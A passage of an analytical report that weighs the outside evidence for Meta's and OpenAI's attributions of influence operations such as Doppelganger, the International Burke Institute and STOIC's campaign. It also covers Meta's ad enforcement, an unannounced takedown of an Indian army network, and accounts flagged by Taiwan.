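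Meta found its part of the network after reviewing information from OpenAI, so the two companies did not discover it independently. Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts, and reported links to actors in Russia. It also found activity that OpenAI had not described, including AI-generated personas on Instagram and fabricated papers placed on academic hosting sites. The network had spent about $6,400 on advertising, some of it in Guatemalan quetzales. Meta evidently did more than repeat OpenAI's findings, but its investigators may well have known OpenAI's attribution before they started, and Meta does not describe the Russian links it found.

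OpenAI found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia. Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, also reports public traces connecting the institute to real people in Israel. Meta's entry does not raise the question of their role. It calls the institute "fabricated" and says the institute only posed as an Israeli institution. If some of the people in Israel knowingly worked for it, that description would be too simple, even if Russians directed the project.

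The institute disputes the accusations and says that it operates in Israel and publishes original research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*. But Radim Polčák, vice-rector of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, whom it listed as an expert, told Šlerka's newsroom that he had nothing to do with the institute. Jessica Brandt, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, reported that it had also listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it. UNICEF denied being a partner. These denials are independent of both companies and are good evidence of deception, but they don't show who was behind it.

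Šlerka also discusses leaked documents showing that the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that Meta connected to Doppelganger in 2022, was planning influence operations as early as 2024. Neither OpenAI nor Meta attributes the institute to the agency. Meta describes several campaigns linked to the agency in the same August report but lists the Burke network separately. The two companies therefore agree on a country, but neither has publicly named an organisation.

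There may be another overlap. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", that placed articles by invented journalists in online newspapers. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) points out that one of the seven invented names, "Michael Harrison", had already appeared in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The name is common, so it is weak evidence of a connection unless the photograph or biography also matches. The operators' Persian prompts are better evidence that the operation was Iranian, and OpenAI could find them without Meta.

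## Has outside evidence borne out Meta's attributions?

Doppelganger is the best test of a Meta attribution, because governments and journalists later obtained internal documents from one of the firms that Meta had named. Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) announced the takedown on 27 September 2022 in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia*, naming only a country, Russia. On 15 December they added that Meta had linked the network to Structura National Technologies, an IT company, and Social Design Agency (SDA), a marketing and political consultancy. They gave no evidence for the link and named no sponsor.

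Outside researchers agreed from the start that the websites and accounts formed one operation. *Doppelganger* (Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues, 2022) described clones of at least 17 news outlets, active since at least May 2022. Meta's *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2022), published the same day, gives the same starting month and a count of more than 60 imitation sites. Neither team could have copied the other's published report, but they may have shared leads, since Meta started from articles by German journalists and had help from DFRLab.

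### Do the sanctions rest on Meta's work?

Three official documents later named the same two firms. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1563* (2023) sanctioned them in July 2023, and the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts* (2024) did so the following March. In September 2024, an FBI agent made a much fuller case in the U.S. Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024).

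| | Operators | Sponsor | Published evidence on the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimmo and Agranovich, December 2022 | SDA, Structura | Not named | None |
| Council of the EU, July 2023 | SDA, Structura | State or state-affiliated bodies "participated" | None |
| U.S. Treasury, March 2024 | SDA, Structura | Presidential Administration | None |
| U.S. Justice Department, September 2024 | SDA, Structura, ANO Dialog | Presidential Administration, in particular Sergei Kiriyenko | Internal papers, account records |

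Both sanctions texts seem to borrow from Meta. The U.S. Treasury used Meta's 2022 phrase "sprawling network of over 60 websites" and repeated Meta's detail that the fake sites used the real sites' cookie acceptance pages. The Council of the EU listed the main target countries as Germany, France, Italy, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, the same five that Nimmo and Agranovich listed, in the same order.

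The borrowing doesn't prove that officials had no other evidence, because those who hold secret evidence may prefer to describe a case in words that are already public. But a reader can't count the sanctions as separate confirmation of who the operators were. The Treasury's claim about the sponsor must have come from another source, because Meta had never mentioned the Presidential Administration. One possible source is material like the Kremlin papers described in Correctiv's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024), which included SDA's proposals. A Western intelligence service had passed those papers to the Washington Post, which reported on them in April 2024, a month after the sanctions.

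The EU also had a French source. According to The Record's *EU sanctions individuals, organizations connected to Russian disinformation network*, the campaign caught regulators' attention after the French government exposed it. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, had found that the administrator login page of War on Fakes, a bogus fact-checking site, redirected to a domain belonging to Reliable Recent News (RRN), the operation's main news brand. A man known to have worked for the state-linked ANO Dialog had updated the War on Fakes domain registration. This evidence adds to what Meta had published, but it points to ANO Dialog rather than the two firms Meta named.

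The Council also sanctioned ANO Dialog, but its stated reasons concern War on Fakes and other propaganda. It tied only SDA, Structura and their founder, Ilya Gambashidze, to the RRN campaign. The FBI agent later summarised all twelve EU listings as punishment for a role in Doppelganger, which overstates their connection to it. Two of the five listed organisations were fronts for Russian military intelligence with a separate network of websites.

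### The FBI's evidence and the leaked files

The affidavit supported the U.S. Justice Department's seizure of 32 internet domains. It only had to show probable cause, and no defendant had contested it when the court issued the warrant. But unlike the earlier documents, it contains evidence that outsiders can weigh.

The best evidence of who ran the operation is a match between SDA's invoices and the fake websites. SDA held at least 27 invoices for translations, with file names that appear to correspond to headlines on the sites. One invoice from December 2023 lists six files, and the agent found all six as articles on fake Washington Post or Fox News sites. SDA also kept a summary of 15 publications about Doppelganger, including Meta's, as examples of foreign efforts to counter "our narratives". A public relations firm might collect press coverage of an accusation against it, but it would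 be less likely to claim the narratives as its own.

Account records provide a check that doesn't depend on SDA's papers. Cookies, the small files that websites leave in a browser, linked an SDA employee's email address to that of Journalisten Freikorps, one of the operation's German brands. The agent inferred that someone had opened both on the same device. This is close to the technical evidence that Stamos wanted before Facebook would name anyone.

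Other parts of the case are weaker. Most logins by the people who registered the imitation domains fell roughly within Moscow business hours, but Moscow shares its time zone with Istanbul and Nairobi. One persona's purchases from the registrar GoDaddy fell between 4:22 a.m. and 6:08 p.m. Moscow time, a span much longer than a business day. Cryptocurrency payments led to a man with Russian identity documents who exchanged money for others and told investigators he didn't know whose it was. This evidence is consistent with a Russian origin but doesn't identify a company.

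Papers from SDA also contain less about Structura than about SDA itself. The agent says Structura and its head, Nikolai Tupikin, met with SDA and Kremlin officials, and notes that Gambashidze founded both firms and that their headquarters are adjacent. Outside evidence therefore supports Meta's attribution to SDA more strongly than its attribution to Structura, though the two firms were evidently close.

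The affidavit's largest addition to Meta's account concerns the operation's sponsor. Gambashidze took notes on at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. Eight of the notes refer to "SVK", whom the FBI identifies as Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. Gambashidze recorded SVK's reactions to proposals, such as "well received" or "need to work". In July 2022 the group chose Germany as its main target after SVK rejected a plan to cover five countries. A note from January 2023 records that the participants had "reported to the President about the project".

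Identifying SVK as Kiriyenko is an inference, but the initials, the setting and SVK's evident seniority all fit him. Gambashidze had less reason to exaggerate his access to the Kremlin in working notes than in a sales pitch. The notes describe a client who reviewed the work and changed its direction, which is much better evidence of sponsorship than a shared political aim.

Journalists obtained similar files the same month. VSquare, an investigative outlet, reported that thousands of files from SDA's servers had reached Delfi Estonia and three German newsrooms, and that the FBI's documents matched them. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that an anonymous source had supplied the files and said that SDA had been hacked. The match is not independent confirmation, because the FBI obtained its SDA papers before June 2024 and has not explained how. Both sets may come from the same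 theft, in which case any forged files would have misled both the FBI and the journalists.

Ukrinform's *Putin’s troll factory leak exposes Russian campaign to undermine Ukraine, manipulate EU* cites European intelligence sources who considered the files authentic, but readers can't examine their reasons. The cookie records are better evidence that the files are authentic, because someone forging SDA documents could not have planted them in an email provider's logs.

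Delfi later obtained another cache. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* reports that it came from a communications platform used by employees of both the Kremlin and SDA, and that it includes screenshots of private correspondence. VSquare reported that the cache points to the Presidential Administration as well as to SDA. If genuine, the cache is more direct evidence of sponsorship than Gambashidze's notes, because it doesn't rely on one man's record of what the client wanted.

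### The operator that Meta missed

The FBI agent divides Doppelganger into two halves that worked together. SDA and Structura ran the sites that imitated real news outlets, while ANO Dialog, headed by Vladimir Tabak, ran the invented brands, including RRN. The same articles appeared on both kinds of site. Meta included RRN in the network it described in 2022 but attributed the whole network to SDA and Structura. Meta was right about SDA, and probably about Structura, but by the FBI's account it left out ANO Dialog. The list of operators may still be incomplete, since EU DisinfoLab notes that another research group has identified a possible third company, Argon Labs.

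The omission matters for OpenAI's findings too. Records that the FBI obtained from OpenAI led to five email addresses behind accounts used to write and edit material for Doppelganger sites. Cookies linked one of them to the address used to register RRN's website, and another, which had a Russian phone number, to 37 more addresses, almost all named after the operation's invented brands. The German site in OpenAI's May 2024 report, grenzezank.com, was registered using the same server as several of those brands.

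These records support OpenAI's decision to link the ChatGPT accounts to Doppelganger, without relying on matching text. But they concern the half of the operation that the FBI attributes to ANO Dialog, which neither OpenAI nor Meta named in its May 2024 report. Anyone who combined OpenAI's findings with Meta's attribution would have concluded that SDA or Structura was behind the accounts, and may well have been wrong.

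In August 2026 Meta attributed two campaigns to ANO Dialog. One used 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages and 13 Instagram accounts to promote the Strong Armenia party and the billionaire Samvel Karapetyan before Armenia's June election. The other, which ANO Dialog coordinated with a Russian public relations firm, used 69 Facebook accounts, 58 Pages, 3 Groups and 14 Instagram accounts. It ran opinion polls with leading questions in Moldova and elsewhere, then advertised the results as trustworthy statistics.

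Meta relied on the US Justice Department to connect ANO Dialog to Doppelganger. It added that Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog network had outsourced work to the same contractor and used similar redirects to disguise links, though neither overlap would be enough by itself to establish the connection.

There is little outside evidence on the two new campaigns. The research group GLOBSEC had already exposed the fictitious polling institute in Moldova, which supports the claim that the polls were deceptive but not the claim about who ran them. *Projects 2026*, published on the blog of Kremlin opponent Khodorkovsky, presents a leaked plan for work on Europe and Armenia. The plan makes a Russian campaign in Armenia more plausible, but it is SDA's and does not show that ANO Dialog ran the campaign Meta removed.

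### STOIC's reported client

Meta and OpenAI both attributed the campaign to the firm STOIC but did not name a client. About a week later, in June 2024, The New York Times cited officials and documents in reporting that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned and paid for the campaign, with a budget of about $2 million. Haaretz also reported that the ministry was behind it. The ministry denied any involvement and said it had no connection to STOIC.

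This reporting is mainly about the sponsor. The journalists already had Meta's report when they published, so they may not have identified STOIC independently, although officials who took part could have confirmed its role from their own knowledge. The claim about the ministry is based on more than motive, but outsiders can't check it as they can the case against SDA, because in that case the FBI attached the original documents to its affidavit.

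If the newspapers are right, Meta made no error, but its entry omitted whether a government had paid to influence an ally's public and politicians, which many readers would most want to know. A platform's records can link an operation to a marketing firm's staff without including anything about the firm's contract.

### How many Doppelganger ads got through?

Meta can identify an operator correctly and still give a misleading picture of how well it contains the operation. In August 2026 Meta wrote that its automated systems quickly block Doppelganger's attempts to advertise, "typically before anyone sees them". Audits of earlier advertising found that many ads had got through. In April 2024 AI Forensics, a European non-profit, searched Meta's public ad library and reported that a pro-Russian campaign had reached more than 38 million accounts in France and Germany since August 2023.

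CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025), a joint audit with Reset Tech and AI Forensics, combined 480 screenshots from the leaked SDA files with more than 8,000 advertisements that the auditors had already detected. The screenshots were from Ads Manager, the page where Facebook's advertisers see their results. The auditors estimated that the ads had received over 123,000 clicks and earned Meta at least $338,000 in the European Union after the sanctions of July 2023. Kyiv Post gives the period as August 2023 to November 2024.

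The audit recorded clicks, and people can't click on an ad that Meta has blocked in advance, so thousands of ads clearly ran. Meta could still be right that it "typically" blocked them. If it had stopped 95% of attempts, for example, 8,000 successful ads would imply 160,000 attempts. Meta did not publish the number of attempts in August 2026, so its claim can't be checked against the audit. The periods also differ, because Meta was describing tactics that Doppelganger had used since late 2024, around the time the audit ends. The ads in the audit averaged about 15 clicks each, which suggests that much of the money bought little attention.

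The screenshots are also good evidence for Meta's attribution, although the auditors were investigating Meta's revenue. SDA had the results of Doppelganger's advertising in its own files. It could have received the screenshots from a subcontractor, but a firm with no part in the campaign would have had little reason to keep hundreds of them.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta under the Digital Services Act on 30 April 2024, partly over deceptive advertising and disinformation. Its preliminary findings of October 2025 covered researchers' access to data and how users report illegal content, but did not resolve the advertising question.

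### A network that Meta did not announce

Meta's systems missed Doppelganger's ads, but in another case the company reportedly knew about a network and left it up for about a year. The Washington Post reported in September 2023 that Facebook's investigators had traced hundreds of fake accounts to the Chinar Corps, an Indian army formation in Kashmir. The accounts praised the army and accused Kashmiri journalists of separatism. Executives in India objected to removing them, partly because they feared that staff could go to prison. Facebook eventually removed the accounts without announcing it publicly. Meta responded that it enforces its policies globally.

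If the Post is right, Meta withheld the investigators' finding about the Indian army, though nothing in the Post's account suggests that they had identified the wrong operator. Meta later published a comparable finding in March 2026, when it attributed a network to the Pakistani military's media wing. Comparisons between countries based on Meta's disclosures therefore partly reflect what Meta was willing to announce, which may depend on how much pressure a government can put on Meta's local staff.

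### Can other platforms check Meta's findings?

Meta's threat indicators give outsiders a starting point, and Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* (2024) followed up one set of them. Meta had named 90 accounts on X in its report for the third quarter of 2023 that it connected to networks on its own apps: 85 from China, three from Iran and two from Russia. X had removed four by mid-February 2024, and it suspended 81 more about 12 days after the Washington Post wrote about the delay.

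The Stanford researchers then found 21 more accounts that resembled the Chinese ones. Like the accounts Meta had named, they posted in English about the US election, and at least one used a photo that appeared to come from a real person's LinkedIn profile. That account claimed to be in Nashville, Arkansas, a town of about 4,000 people, as did nine of the 85 that Meta had named. Unrelated fake accounts would be unlikely to choose the same small town so often, which is good support for treating these accounts as one operation.

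This research doesn't test the attribution to China, because the researchers started from Meta's list, looked for similar accounts and accepted Meta's view of their origin. X's suspensions don't settle the matter either, because X could have acted on the fake profiles, or on the bad publicity, without forming a view about who ran them. The researchers said X might have disagreed with Meta's findings or been unable to confirm them.

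The same caution applies when Meta removes accounts that someone else flagged. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe*, a Reuters story from November 2026, reports that Taiwan had flagged nearly 2,700 accounts, mainly on Meta's Threads app, before local elections on 28 November. Officials believed the accounts belonged to a Chinese campaign. Meta removed the accounts, many of which its systems had already disabled, but it called them "low-quality fake accounts" and said that none had posted about election topics and most had no followers. It did not attribute them to China or even describe them as a single network.

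Taiwan's published evidence is stronger for batch creation than for a Chinese influence operation. The government sorted 2,400 of the accounts into 27 clusters, each with similar Chinese names and different numbers. About 74% listed China as their location, which is odd if the operators were posing as ordinary Taiwanese, as another official said. The government's report placed the operators in "China or Russia".

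Taiwan also flagged about 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, and these may be stronger evidence of a campaign. One official described accounts that began with harmless posts about subjects such as fortune-telling, then attacked candidates and announced that they would not vote. This seems to conflict with Meta's statement that none of the accounts had posted about the election. Either the official was describing other accounts, or Taiwan and Meta disagree about what counts as an election topic. A published list of the accounts and their posts would show which explanation is correct.
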